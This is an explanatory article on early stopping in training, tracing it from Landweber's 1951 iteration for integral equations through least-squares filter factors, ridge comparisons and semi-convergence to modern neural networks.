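# Early stopping: ending training before a model learns the noise, from Landweber iteration to deep networks

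## What early stopping is and what it guards against

Early stopping ends an iterative fitting procedure before it converges. Such a procedure adjusts a model in many small steps, each of which typically brings the model closer to its training data. Real data contain errors. The model mostly learns the pattern that runs through the data in the early steps and mostly learns the errors later, when its predictions for new cases can get worse even as its fit to the training data improves. Stopping in between keeps the pattern and leaves out most of the errors. Engineers now use the technique mainly for neural networks, but the idea goes back to an iterative method in numerical mathematics that Louis Landweber published in 1951.

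A program can learn to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 small greyscale training images, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Some of the labels are wrong. The neural network textbook Deep Learning with Python reproduces several of the mislabelled images, including a 4. A program that learns to match that image's wrong label may read similar 4s as 9s.

### Loss, gradient descent and epochs

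A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The digit reader takes the 784 pixel values of an image (28 rows of 28) and turns them into ten probabilities, one for each digit. Training is a search for weights that make these probabilities agree with the labels, and the search needs a measure of disagreement, the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled digit. If an image carries the label 4 and the network gives 4 a probability of 0.99, the loss on that image is 0.01. If the network gives 4 a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The training loss is the average over all n training images,

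L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)],

where w stands for the whole list of weights and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on image i.

Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ).

Here wₜ is the iterate, the set of weights after step t, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. Even a modest network has hundreds of thousands of weights, so computing the slopes one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass from the network's output back to its input, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer and reusing the results from the layer it has just processed.

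In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of images. Michael Nielsen's online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning presents this variant, stochastic gradient descent, as the standard learning algorithm for neural networks. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 48,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch is 375 steps. Early stopping means deciding how many epochs to run, and the rule used to decide is called the stopping criterion.

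### Signal, noise and overfitting

The signal is the part of the data that follows a rule and so carries over to new cases, such as the strokes that most people's 4s have in common. The noise is random error, such as an inaccurate measurement or a wrong label. The loss does not distinguish between the two. A 4 labeled 9 enters the average in the same way as a real 9, and gradient descent will lower the loss on both if it runs for long enough and the network has enough weights.

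One exercise in Deep Learning with Python shuffles the MNIST labels at random, so they become pure noise with no relation to the images. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units then trains on them for 100 epochs. Its training loss falls, but its accuracy on images outside the training set stays at about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. The network has roughly 407,000 weights for 48,000 training images, enough to store the labels one by one. This is memorisation, which means fitting the labels of individual training examples that no shared rule predicts. A network that fits the training data exactly, noise included, has reached interpolation.

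Shuffled labels are an extreme case, because they leave no signal to learn. The usual problem is overfitting, which means fitting the training data in ways that make predictions on new data worse. Wrong labels (label noise) are only one source of it. Some questions have no single right answer. Two people may disagree about whether a banana in a photograph is ripe, and the same air pressure may come before rain on one day and sunshine on another. Chance also produces false patterns. If a word occurs in 54 positive reviews and 46 negative ones, a model is likely to treat it as evidence of a good review, even though 100 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

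The same textbook shows how much such coincidences can reduce accuracy. It appends 784 random numbers to the 784 pixels of each MNIST image, and 784 zeros to each image in a second copy of the dataset. Both copies hold the same information about the digits, but the network trained with the random numbers is about one percentage point less accurate on held-out images than the one trained with the zeros.

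Regularisation covers techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly so that it predicts better on new data. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and pruning removes some weights altogether. Early stopping leaves the loss and the network unchanged and limits the number of training steps. Lutz Prechelt's *Early Stopping* groups it with weight decay because both shrink the effective range of each weight. Early stopping does this because a network that starts from small weights and takes few steps cannot move far from where it began. Ying's *An Overview of Overfitting and its Solutions* (2019) instead lists early stopping and regularisation as separate strategies, alongside reducing the network and expanding the data.

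### Training, validation and test sets

A model's error on its training data is a poor guide to its error on other data, as the shuffled labels show. Practitioners therefore divide their data into three parts. They compute gradients on the training set. As training proceeds, they measure the model's error on the validation set, which is kept out of training, to estimate how the model would do on new data. They don't use the test set to train the model or to decide when to stop, only to measure the final model's error, called the test error.

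The final score needs a third set of data, because the validation error at the chosen epoch tends to be a little too low. Validation error fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the lowest value is partly luck. Deep Learning with Python describes the effect as an information leak, since each choice that depends on the validation set passes some information about that set into the model. A single choice leaks very little, but someone who runs many experiments and adjusts the model after each one can overfit the validation set without ever training on it.

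### The two error curves

The textbook picture of early stopping plots training error and validation error against the number of epochs. At first both fall. The model is underfitting: it has not yet captured all the signal, and nearly everything it learns from the training set also helps on new data. Later, the training error keeps falling, while the validation error levels off, reaches a minimum and begins to rise. The best time to stop is at that minimum. Prechelt remarks that most introductory papers on training neural networks contain such a diagram, and he presents his own version as an idealisation.

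Network size strongly affects how soon the training and validation loss curves diverge, as three MNIST runs in Deep Learning with Python illustrate. The smallest model has no hidden layer, and over 20 epochs its validation loss drops to about 0.26 and stays there. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units fits the data quickly and starts to overfit after eight epochs. A network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units starts to overfit almost immediately.

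Validation performance does not always rise and then fall during training, although the book describes this pattern as universal. Performance never started to fall in 20 epochs for the book's own smallest model, and the book's remedy is to use a bigger one. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* (2026) also reports that large image classifiers do best on test data after they have fitted every random label in the training set. Real validation curves are also jagged, with many small dips, which makes the best point hard to recognise during training.

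Early stopping helps most when the data are noisy. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, neural networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so there is a period in training when a model has learned most of the signal and little of the noise. When the labels are clean and the classes truly separate, as with photographs of cats and dogs, stopping early tends not to improve accuracy significantly. The textbook describes early stopping as crucial for predicting which patients will die. Patients with the same records can have different outcomes, so some of what a model could learn from any one patient is chance.

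### Learning-speed slow-down

Training usually goes from useful to harmful gradually. In between is the learning-speed slow-down, the stage at which further training brings little improvement and the model is learning mostly noise. This happens because gradient descent moves fastest along the patterns that the data determine most strongly, and noise makes up much of what remains.

Suppose 2% of the digit reader's 48,000 training labels are wrong, which makes 960 images, and the network has already learned to read. For every image, it gives the digit that the writer actually drew a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine. A correctly labelled image then has a loss of 0.01, and a wrongly labelled one has a loss of 6.8. The 960 wrong labels account for about 93% of the training loss. The other 47,040 images account for only about 7%, so any large further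 drop in the loss has to come from memorising the mistakes.

The phrase seems rare. The abstract of Ying's survey recommends stopping before performance stops improving, which is close in meaning, but does not use the phrase. Other works describe the stage without naming it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) allows early stopping to be triggered by either performance on the validation set or "a general slow down in model improvement on the training objective". Prechelt assumes that overfitting often begins only once training error is falling slowly, and one of his stopping criteria tolerates a rise in validation error while training is still progressing quickly.

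A flat curve does not prove that the model has started learning noise. A learning rate that is too low can make training so slow that it appears to have stalled, with plenty of signal still to learn. The "learning slowdown" covered in Nielsen's textbook, in the chapter that begins with LibreTexts' *The cross entropy cost function*, has a different cause. It happens when a sigmoid unit's output is so close to 0 or 1 that its response curve is nearly flat and its gradient nearly zero, however clean the data.

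### Saving computation and improving predictions

People stop training early for two purposes, and both are called early stopping. One is to save computation. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines early stopping as interrupting a learner's training once its learning curve has converged. By then the model is about as good as it will get, and more epochs would waste time and electricity. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions models that train for days on eight or more graphics processors at once, where a well-tuned stopping criterion can save an employer many thousands of dollars.

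The other purpose is to improve predictions, when further training would make them worse. The two purposes would lead to different choices if computing were free. Someone stopping to save money would keep training, perhaps for slightly more accuracy, while someone whose model had begun to fit wrong labels would still stop at the same epoch.

Early stopping can save training time or keep a model from fitting noise, and the two purposes are easy to confuse because a flat validation curve is a reason to stop for either one. They differ when a network has learned all there is to learn from clean, separable data. It has no noise to fit, so stopping it early saves time and leaves its predictions about as good as they were. *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* (2021) nevertheless treats "has my neural network stopped learning?" and "has it started fitting noise?" as equivalent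 questions, and answers them with a statistical test on the curve of held-out accuracy. The gain it reports is in time. The test ends training in at most 77% of the steps that most popular criteria need, with no meaningful loss of final accuracy, while two criteria that stop even sooner lose 2–4%. Early stopping improves predictions by limiting how much noise a model fits, and the number of steps first mattered because of noise in measurements, well before anyone trained a deep network.

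## Why gradient descent fits signal before noise

For a linear model with squared-error loss, gradient descent is the same as Landweber's iteration. Each step follows a simple formula, which shows exactly what the early steps fit and what they leave for later. Much of this account carries over to some neural networks, even though they are not linear.

### Splitting the problem into directions

Suppose someone uses least squares to predict a building's heating bill from two thermometers hung side by side on an outside wall. The readings nearly always agree, and the bill is high when both are low, so the data determine the sum of the two weights well but the difference poorly, since only the few days when the thermometers disagree provide information about the difference. Every least-squares problem splits into independent directions, called singular directions, which here are the sum and the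 difference.

The data determine a direction more strongly when the inputs vary more along it. Let s be the average squared size of the input along the direction, taken over the n training examples. This is the square of the direction's singular value after dividing the table of inputs by √n. For the thermometers, s is large for the sum and tiny for the difference.

The training loss is half the average squared difference between the measured outputs and the predictions. Written in terms of the singular directions, it becomes

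L(w) = L_min + ½ · [s₁(w₁ − ŵ₁)² + s₂(w₂ − ŵ₂)² + …].

Here w₁ is the weight along direction 1, and ŵ₁ is the value it takes in the full least-squares solution, which training approaches if nobody stops it. No term mixes two directions, so gradient descent works on each one separately, and from here on w can stand for the weight along a single direction. The slope of the loss there is s(w − ŵ). With a learning rate of h (the η of the previous section), a step is

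wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + hs(ŵ − wₜ).

Each step closes a fraction hs of the gap that is left. After t steps from a start at zero, a fraction (1 − hs)ᵗ of the gap remains, so

wₜ = [1 − (1 − hs)ᵗ] · ŵ.

The expression in square brackets is the filter factor f, the fraction of the full solution that training has fitted so far. It rises from 0 towards 1 if h is small enough to keep hs below 1 in every direction. With h = 0.5, each step closes half of the remaining gap in a direction with s = 1, but only 0.5% of it in a direction with s = 0.01. In a direction with s = 0, f stays at 0 because the training inputs do not vary along it.

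### Shrinking bias and growing variance

If every measured output carries a random error of variance σ², the full solution ŵ along a direction misses the true weight w* by a random amount of variance σ²/(ns). This equals v/s, where v = σ²/n is the noise variance left after averaging over the examples. The variance is large in a weak direction, where s is small, because a large change in the weight there hardly changes the predictions on the training data, so fitting even a little noise takes a large weight. For example, a few unusual bills on days when the thermometers disagreed can give one thermometer a large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

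The expected squared error of the weight after t steps has two parts:

E(wₜ − w*)² = (1 − hs)²ᵗ · w*² + [1 − (1 − hs)ᵗ]² · v/s.

The first part is the squared bias, the error from signal that training has not yet fitted. It shrinks with every step. The second is the variance, the error from noise that training has fitted, and it grows towards v/s. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives the same sum for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. In that limit, h and t matter only through their product, the training time T = ht, and (1 − hs)ᵗ becomes exp(−Ts).

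The filter factor f = w*²/(w*² + v/s) minimizes the expected error. It is close to 1 when the signal in a direction far exceeds the noise and close to 0 when the noise dominates. With any noise it is less than 1, so some finite stopping time always gives a smaller expected weight error than the full solution. Near the end of training, finishing the fit removes squared bias proportional to the square of the gap between the filter factor and 1, but adds variance proportional to the gap itself, so it increases the expected error.

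That guarantee covers errors in the weights, and it can fail for predictions on new inputs when there are more weights than examples. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) gives conditions under which stopping early helps and others under which it doesn't. For some kernel methods, which extend least squares to nonlinear functions, stopping early never helps.

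### A worked example

Consider a problem with two directions, h = 0.5 and v = 0.01. The strong direction has s = 1 and a true weight of 1, and the weak one has s = 0.01 and a true weight of 0.2. Both weights start at zero. The table gives the expected squared error of each weight and the share of the reducible training error that training has removed. The reducible training error is the amount above the minimum, which the full solution reaches.

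| Step | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total | Reducible training error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.040 | 1.040 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 0.292 | 74.2% |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.062 | 97.5% |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 99.2% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.997 | over 99.9% |

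The total error is lowest at step 7, when the strong weight is within 1% of its full solution and the weak weight has moved about 3% of the way to its own. After that, further training barely changes the strong weight and mostly fits noise in the weak direction. By step 1,000 the total error is almost back to its starting value.

The last column shows learning slowing down. Gradient descent removes 99% of the reducible training error in seven steps but takes until about step 232 to remove 99.9%, when the weight error is roughly ten times what it was at step 7. The reducible training error that remains after step 7 lies almost entirely in the weak direction, and 96% of it is noise. This is because noise adds the same amount, v = 0.01, to the reducible training error in every direction, while the signal adds s·w*², which is 1 in the strong direction and 0.0004 in the weak one.

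Errors in weights matter less if the weights hardly affect predictions. If new inputs spread over the directions as the training inputs do, the prediction error is the sum of each weight's error multiplied by s. It falls to 0.0103 at step 7 and rises to only 0.02 in the full solution, a doubling instead of a twentyfold rise. But real problems tend to have many weak directions, and every direction fitted to the end adds v to the prediction error. With a hundred copies of the weak direction instead of one, the prediction error matches the table's "Total" column exactly. Training then slows down with nearly half of the reducible training error remaining, and 96% of that remainder is again noise. Stopping only after 99% of the training error had disappeared would have worked in the first version of the problem but failed badly in the second.

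### Stopping time as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, also limits noise through a filter factor, s/(s + λ). In weak directions this is approximately s/λ, while the filter factor of gradient descent is approximately s·ht, since each of the t steps adds about hs. The two are equal when λ = 1/(ht), so stopping after a training time T = ht acts much like a ridge penalty of 1/T. In both methods, directions with s well above 1/T come close to their full solution and directions with s well below it stay near zero.

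In between, the two factors differ by a limited amount. Let x = Ts. Gradient flow has the factor 1 − e⁻ˣ, and ridge with λ = 1/T has x/(1 + x). At x = 1 these are 0.63 and 0.50. Ali and colleagues use two inequalities to bound the error. Since e⁻ˣ is never larger than 1/(1 + x), the bias of gradient flow is never larger than that of ridge. Since 1 − e⁻ˣ is never more than 1.2985 times x/(1 + x), its variance is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. Both bounds hold in every direction, so at every training time the expected weight error of gradient flow, summed over directions, is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty, for any inputs and true weights.

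The bound also covers prediction error at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true weights with no preferred direction, and they left open whether it holds for every fixed set of weights. On that average, when gradient flow stops at its best time and ridge uses its best penalty, gradient flow's error is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's. In simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 features, gradient flow's error was at most 1.22 times ridge's along the whole path, and its lowest error was 0.4% above ridge's lowest.

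### Where early stopping and ridge differ

Ridge applies one penalty to all directions, while gradient descent in effect gives each direction its own. Ali and colleagues show that each iterate exactly solves a ridge problem whose penalty in each direction is s/[(1 − hs)⁻ᵗ − 1]. At step 7 of the worked example, the penalty is 0.008 in the strong direction and 0.28 in the weak one.

Whether gradient descent or ridge does better depends on where the signal lies. Ridge produces the best filter factor, w*²/(w*² + v/s), when its penalty is v/w*². In the worked example, the ideal penalties are therefore 0.01 and 0.25, very close to those that gradient descent applies at step 7. Ridge must use the same penalty in both directions, and its best choice, about 0.09, leaves a total error of 0.058, compared with 0.048 for gradient descent.

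If the true weights are about equally large in all directions, then v/w*² is about the same everywhere and one penalty suits every direction. In *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, Stark and Steinberger (2025) model this case by treating the true weights as random with no preferred direction. They prove that if the data have at least two directions of different nonzero strength, plain gradient descent has a higher error than the best ridge solution at any stopping time. The gap can be tiny. If both true weights in the worked example are 1, the best ridge penalty gives an error of 0.5099 and the best stopping time, about step 138, gives 0.5100.

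Stark and Steinberger also prove that early stopping becomes unnecessary once the loss contains a large enough penalty. If the penalty strength λ is at least its ideal value and the learning rate is small enough, the expected error on new data falls at every step, so the usual U-shaped curve disappears. The variance still grows, but the bias falls faster. They therefore recommend estimating the ideal penalty from the data and then training for as long as the computing budget allows. They note that these results no longer hold if the true weights line up with the strongest direction in the data, which is close to the situation in the worked example.

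*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* reaches a similar result for classification. In its synthetic model, a linear rule with no preferred direction produces most of the labels, and the rest are random. Whenever early stopping helps in this model, the best ridge penalty does slightly better than the best stopping time.

Gradient descent outperforms ridge regression by more than a constant factor when the signal is concentrated in the strong directions. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on new inputs, for any true weights whose signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise. It assumes that the linear model is correct and that the inputs are, after rescaling, independent and free of extreme values. Under these assumptions, for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which the error of gradient descent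 is at most a constant times that of ridge. This extends the earlier comparison to fixed true weights, but the constant may exceed 1.69.

The reverse is false. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which the strength of the i-th direction falls off as i⁻ᵃ, and a number r measures how far the signal concentrates in the strong directions. With n examples, the error of gradient descent stopped at the right time shrinks as n to the power −2ar/(1 + 2ar), and no method can guarantee a faster rate over the whole class of problems. Ridge matches this rate up to r = 1. For larger r, it can do no better than n to the power −2a/(1 + 2a), an effect known as saturation. With a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −0.92 for gradient descent and −0.80 for ridge. Leaving constants aside, that makes ridge's error about three times as large at 10,000 examples and more than five times as large at a million. Ridge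 saturates because a penalty large enough to suppress the weak directions also shrinks the strong ones, whereas under gradient descent the shrinkage of the strong directions decays exponentially as training continues.

### From least squares to networks

Linear networks, which have the layout of a neural network but lack its nonlinear activation functions, were the first step from least squares towards neural networks. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, found that their validation error depends heavily on the initial weights and can rise and fall during long training, within a range he could compute. He tested the analysis on a speech-labelling task. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, proved that under simple assumptions there is a single best stopping time if the initial weights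 are small enough.

The starting point matters in the error formula above. If a weight starts at w₀ instead of zero, the bias term becomes (1 − hs)²ᵗ(w₀ − w*)². In a weak direction this initial error takes hundreds of steps to fade. If the weak weight in the worked example starts at 2, the best stopping time moves from step 7 to about step 288, and the lowest total error rises from 0.048 to 0.77. The formula also allows the error to rise for a while and then fall again, because many directions of middling strength that contain only noise can raise it before a weaker direction that contains signal lowers it.

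The usual way to analyse a nonlinear network is to approximate it. If the network is very wide, each weight needs to move only slightly during training, so the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. The problem is then least squares again, with the slopes of the output at the start of training as the features. The products of these slopes for pairs of inputs form a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. The eigenvalues of the table of kernel values for the training set take the place of s in the exponential filter factors, so gradient descent fits patterns with large eigenvalues early and those with small eigenvalues late. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) study gradient descent in kernel regression directly. They prove that, with a suitable stopping time, its error shrinks at the best possible rate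 for several families of kernels, including those that describe smooth functions, and they show a close connection to ridge regression with the same kernel.

The approximation holds the kernel fixed, but networks used in practice change their internal features as they learn, so a direction's strength may change during training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* acknowledges that its kernel analysis reproduces the behaviour of large image classifiers but does not explain how training gives them features with the right properties. The least-squares mechanism is therefore proven for linear models and fixed kernels, and is a plausible explanation for ordinary deep networks.

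### The signal must lie in the strong directions

Gradient descent fits directions in order of strength, regardless of which ones hold signal, so early stopping works well when the stronger directions generally hold more of it. Swapping the true weights in the worked example gives the strong direction a weight of 0.2 and the weak one a weight of 1. The error again starts at 1.04, but it is still 0.94 at step 7 because most of the signal lies in the weak direction, which has barely been fitted. The error reaches its minimum of 0.51 at about step 138. The training curve still flattens within the first few steps, but half of the remaining reducible error is now signal, and stopping there would miss most of what the model could learn.

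*No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (Cataltepe, Abu-Mostafa and Magdon-Ismail, 1999) states the objection in general form. If training is equally likely to produce any model with a given training error, then stopping at a fixed training error above the minimum raises the expected error on new data.

For least squares, a symmetry argument shows why. Any weights w have the same training error as their reflection through the full solution ŵ, which is 2ŵ − w. Squared error on new data is convex, so its average over the pair is at least the error at ŵ. Averaged over all such pairs, models with more than the minimum training error therefore do no better than the full solution. In the worked example, the mirror image of the step-7 iterate has a weak weight nearly twice that of ŵ, with an expected error of 3.9 in that weight. The pair's average error is 1.97, compared with 1.0 for the full solution.

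Of all the weights with a given training error, gradient descent started from zero reaches a set in which the weak directions are still close to zero, never the mirror image. This helps only if the true weights are also small in those directions. So early stopping can still help, but the theorem shows that its benefit depends on this assumption. An earlier version of *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (1998) makes the same point by describing regularisation methods as equivalent to early stopping with a certain non-uniform prior, under which some solutions are more likely than others before anyone looks at the data.

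For least squares, the prior can be written down. Ali and colleagues show that the gradient-flow solution at any time T is the best possible estimate if the true weights come from a particular normal distribution centered on zero, wide in strong directions and narrow in weak ones. For discrete steps, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.13 for the strong weight and 0.19 for the weak one at step 7 of the worked example. The true weights were 1 and 0.2, both typical of this prior, which is why stopping there did so well. After the swap, the weak weight of 1 is more than five standard deviations from zero.

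Gradient descent can learn a signal slowly even when it lies in the strongest direction. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with n examples in which a single strong direction holds the whole signal, while the rest of the inputs' variation spreads over at least n² very weak directions. With so many weak directions, each training example has a combination of weak features that barely overlaps with those of other examples, and gradient descent can use it to fit part of that example's label. As this reduces the training error, less error remains to push the strong weight towards its true value. The error on new data shrinks no faster than n to the power −0.2 at any stopping time, even when the outputs contain no noise. On the same problem, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once reaches an error of order (log n)/n, because each step uses an example whose label has not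 yet been partly fitted through its weak features.

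## Landweber's iteration and stopping at the noise level

In an inverse problem, we infer a cause from its measured effect, such as a sharp scene from a blurred photograph. Least squares is sensitive to noise when the data determine some directions only weakly, and in inverse problems nearly every direction is weak. Numerical analysts who solved these problems step by step had to decide when to stop. Their best-understood rule is to stop once the mismatch between the solution and the measurements is about as large as the measurement error.

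### Why small errors ruin the exact solution

Many inverse problems take the form of a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind,

f(x) = ∫ k(x, y) g(y) dy.

Here f is the measured effect, g is the unknown cause, and the kernel k(x, y) describes how strongly the cause at y influences the effect at x. For the photograph, g is the brightness of the scene, f is the brightness of the blurred picture, and k describes how light from each point spreads. Each value of f is a weighted sum of many values of g, so the integral averages out fine detail, and solving the equation requires recovering it.

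Working out a car's speed from a record of its position is a simple case, since the distance covered is the sum of the speed over time. Suppose the record contains an error of 10 centimetres that swings back and forth about three times a second. The speed that fits this record exactly is wrong by up to about 7 km/h. If the same error swings ten times as fast, the speed is wrong by up to 72 km/h. Any position error, however small, can produce an arbitrarily large speed error if it oscillates fast enough.

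Tal (1967), in *Numerical Solution of Fredholm Integral Equation of the First Kind*, a report for the US National Environmental Satellite Center, explains that adding a rapid oscillation such as sin(nt) to the solution barely changes the data when n is large, because the integral averages it out. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the solution contains the oscillation. A finer grid does not help, because it brings in directions that the data determine even more weakly, and the computed solutions oscillate.

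Fast oscillations are weak singular directions, meaning that their singular values σ are tiny. The exact solution divides the data's component in each direction by its σ, so a small data error in a weak direction becomes a large error in the solution. In 1910 Picard showed that a solution exists only if the squares of these quotients have a finite sum. Exact data meet this condition because the integral has already shrunk their weak components. Random error of equal size in every direction violates it, because the singular values fall towards zero and the sum grows without limit.

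### Landweber's formula

For equations of the second kind, in which the unknown function also stands outside the integral, mathematicians already had an iterative method, due to Neumann. For the first kind, Hellinger and Toeplitz had remarked that no such method was available. Landweber (1951), in *An Iteration Formula for Fredholm Integral Equations of the First Kind*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, supplied one. Write K for the operation that turns g into f, and Kᵀ for the same integral with x and y exchanged in the kernel. Landweber's formula is then

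gₙ = gₙ₋₁ + Kᵀ(f − K gₙ₋₁).

The difference f − K gₙ₋₁ is the residual, the part of the data that the current iterate leaves unexplained.

Landweber's iteration is gradient descent on least squares. The loss is half the total squared residual, ½‖f − Kg‖², and its gradient is −Kᵀ(f − Kg). A step against the gradient with a learning rate of 1 gives Landweber's formula. Landweber proved that each step multiplies the remaining gap in a direction by 1 − σ², as in the previous section. The gap therefore shrinks only if σ² is below 2, which Landweber guaranteed by rescaling the equation until the integral of k² was at most 2.

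The classical alternative was to build the solution from the first n singular functions. Landweber considered this of little practical value because the singular functions are tedious to compute. His formula needs only ordinary numerical integration, and he proved that its iterates have the same convergence properties as the truncated series. If a solution exists and the singular functions can represent it, both sequences converge to it in mean square.

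### What Landweber wrote about stopping

Landweber advised stopping early, but not because of measurement noise. He wanted to compute the flow of air or water around elongated bodies such as airships and torpedoes. His method was to replace the body with a row of doublets along its axis and choose their strengths so that the combined flow follows the body's surface. A doublet is a source and a sink of fluid placed very close together. The strengths satisfy an equation of the first kind. Von Kármán had pointed out that sources and sinks on the axis can represent only exceptional bodies exactly, so the equation usually has no exact solution.

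Landweber's warning about stopping comes in his discussion of the truncated series. Adding terms reduces the average squared residual even when the equation has no solution, but he saw a "disagreeable possibility" that beyond some number of terms the error in satisfying the equation might grow at particular points. He advised checking this error at each step and stopping once it exceeded an acceptable value anywhere. After proving the matching theorems for his iteration, he added that the same remarks applied to it. Later authors instead stopped because the solution itself gets worse even as the overall residual keeps shrinking.

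The thesis also contains a computation that Landweber stopped early. To reduce the computation, he used an iteration with the original kernel in place of the combined operation KᵀK, and he noted that his convergence theorems did not cover it. The body was five times as long as it was thick, and a formula defined its shape, so the data contained no measurement noise. The stream function should be zero on the body's surface. In the middle of the body, its error fell from 1,244 millionths to 311, then 71, then 10. Near the nose, the error fell from 565 millionths to 91 and then 41, but rose to 70 at the fourth approximation. Landweber stopped there and kept the fourth approximation, whose surface he estimated to be off by about one per cent of the maximum radius.

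Landweber reports that Weinig tried to solve this problem in 1928 with an iteration whose successive approximations diverged, and that Weinig recommended extrapolating one step backwards to obtain a solution. Presumably, if each step moves the approximation away from the solution, undoing a step brings it closer. Early stopping instead relies on the first steps moving the approximation closer to the solution.

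### The 1960s and 1970s

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu trace early stopping to the 1970s, particularly to a paper by Strand on Landweber's iteration, but its main ingredients are older. In a report of January 1967, Tal gave the filter factor for steepest descent, which is gradient descent with a particular choice of step size. He used it to explain that the early iterates are smooth because they contain little of the components with small eigenvalues. With the simple version of the method, Tal saw no oscillation even after 200 steps. With a faster version, which combines several descent directions in each step, the first few iterates approached the solution but later ones usually diverged to infinity.

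Tal also used smoothness to choose among the iterates. The smallest residual was only a rough guide to the best one, since several iterates typically had residuals of about the same size. In his experiments the solutions were smooth functions such as polynomials, and the smoothest iterate was always the best. This amounts to a rule that doesn't require knowing how large the errors in the data are, but it depends on the true solution being smooth.

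Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, studied a more general formula,

gₙ = gₙ₋₁ + D Kᵀ(f − K gₙ₋₁),

where D is a fixed operator that the user chooses. Strand analysed how the iteration responds to each singular function and derived a quantitative method of choosing D to shape that response. If D is a function of KᵀK, one step closes a fraction s·D(s) of the gap in a direction with s = σ². Take D(s) = s/(s² + 0.0009) as an illustration. One step then closes 92% of the gap at s = 0.1, 10% at s = 0.01 and 0.1% at s = 0.001. Landweber's own formula, with D = 1, closes 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The new choice fits directions of middling strength much faster while leaving the weakest ones almost untouched.

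Controlling the response also controls how much noise an iterate contains, which may be why later authors credit Strand with early stopping. But Strand's abstract mentions only convergence and the response to singular functions, not noise or stopping. Strand also cites earlier work on such equations by Fridman in 1956 and Bakushinskii in 1967. *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, a later textbook, explicitly states that the number of steps determines the filter factors and so acts as the regularisation parameter.

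### Semi-convergence

With noisy data, Landweber's iterates typically first approach the true solution and then move away from it, a pattern called semi-convergence. The two-direction example from the previous section shows this. The squared singular values are 1 and 0.01, the true weights are 1 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.5. Exact measurements would be 1 and 0.02, but suppose the actual ones are off by 0.06 and −0.08, an error of norm 0.1. The solution that fits them exactly is 1.06 and −0.6, which is 0.80 from the truth.

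| Step | Size of residual | Distance from true solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.062 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.441 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.798 |

The distance from the truth is smallest at step 4, but the residual falls at every step, so one can find the turning point from the residual only by comparing it with something else.

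The error that noise adds to the solution grows at most as fast as the square root of the number of steps. With a step size of 1 and no s above 1, a data error of size e in one direction adds e·[1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]/√s to the solution after k steps. The bracket is at most 1 and also at most ks, so it is at most √(ks), and the added error is at most e·√k. Since this bound holds in every direction, noise of total size δ adds at most δ√k. Meanwhile, the error from unfitted signal keeps shrinking, so the iteration can usefully run longer when the data contain less noise.

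### Stopping when the residual reaches the noise level

The discrepancy principle supplies the missing comparison. Suppose δ is a known upper limit on the size of the noise. The true solution itself does not fit noisy data exactly, and its residual is the noise, of size at most δ. There is no reason to demand a closer fit than the truth achieves. The rule is to stop at the first step k for which

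‖f − K gₖ‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a constant of 1 or slightly more. In the example δ is 0.1, and with τ = 1 the rule stops at step 4, which is the best step. With τ = 2 it stops at step 3, where the error is 0.221 instead of 0.212.

The rule does not always work so well. If the noise in the weak direction had been +0.08 instead of −0.08, it would have pushed the weight towards its true value, and the best step would have been about step 45, with an error of 0.06. The rule would have stopped at step 6, with an error of 0.18. The signal in the weak direction contributes only 0.02 to measurements that may be wrong by 0.1, so continuing past step 6 is a bet that the noise happens to point the same way as the signal.

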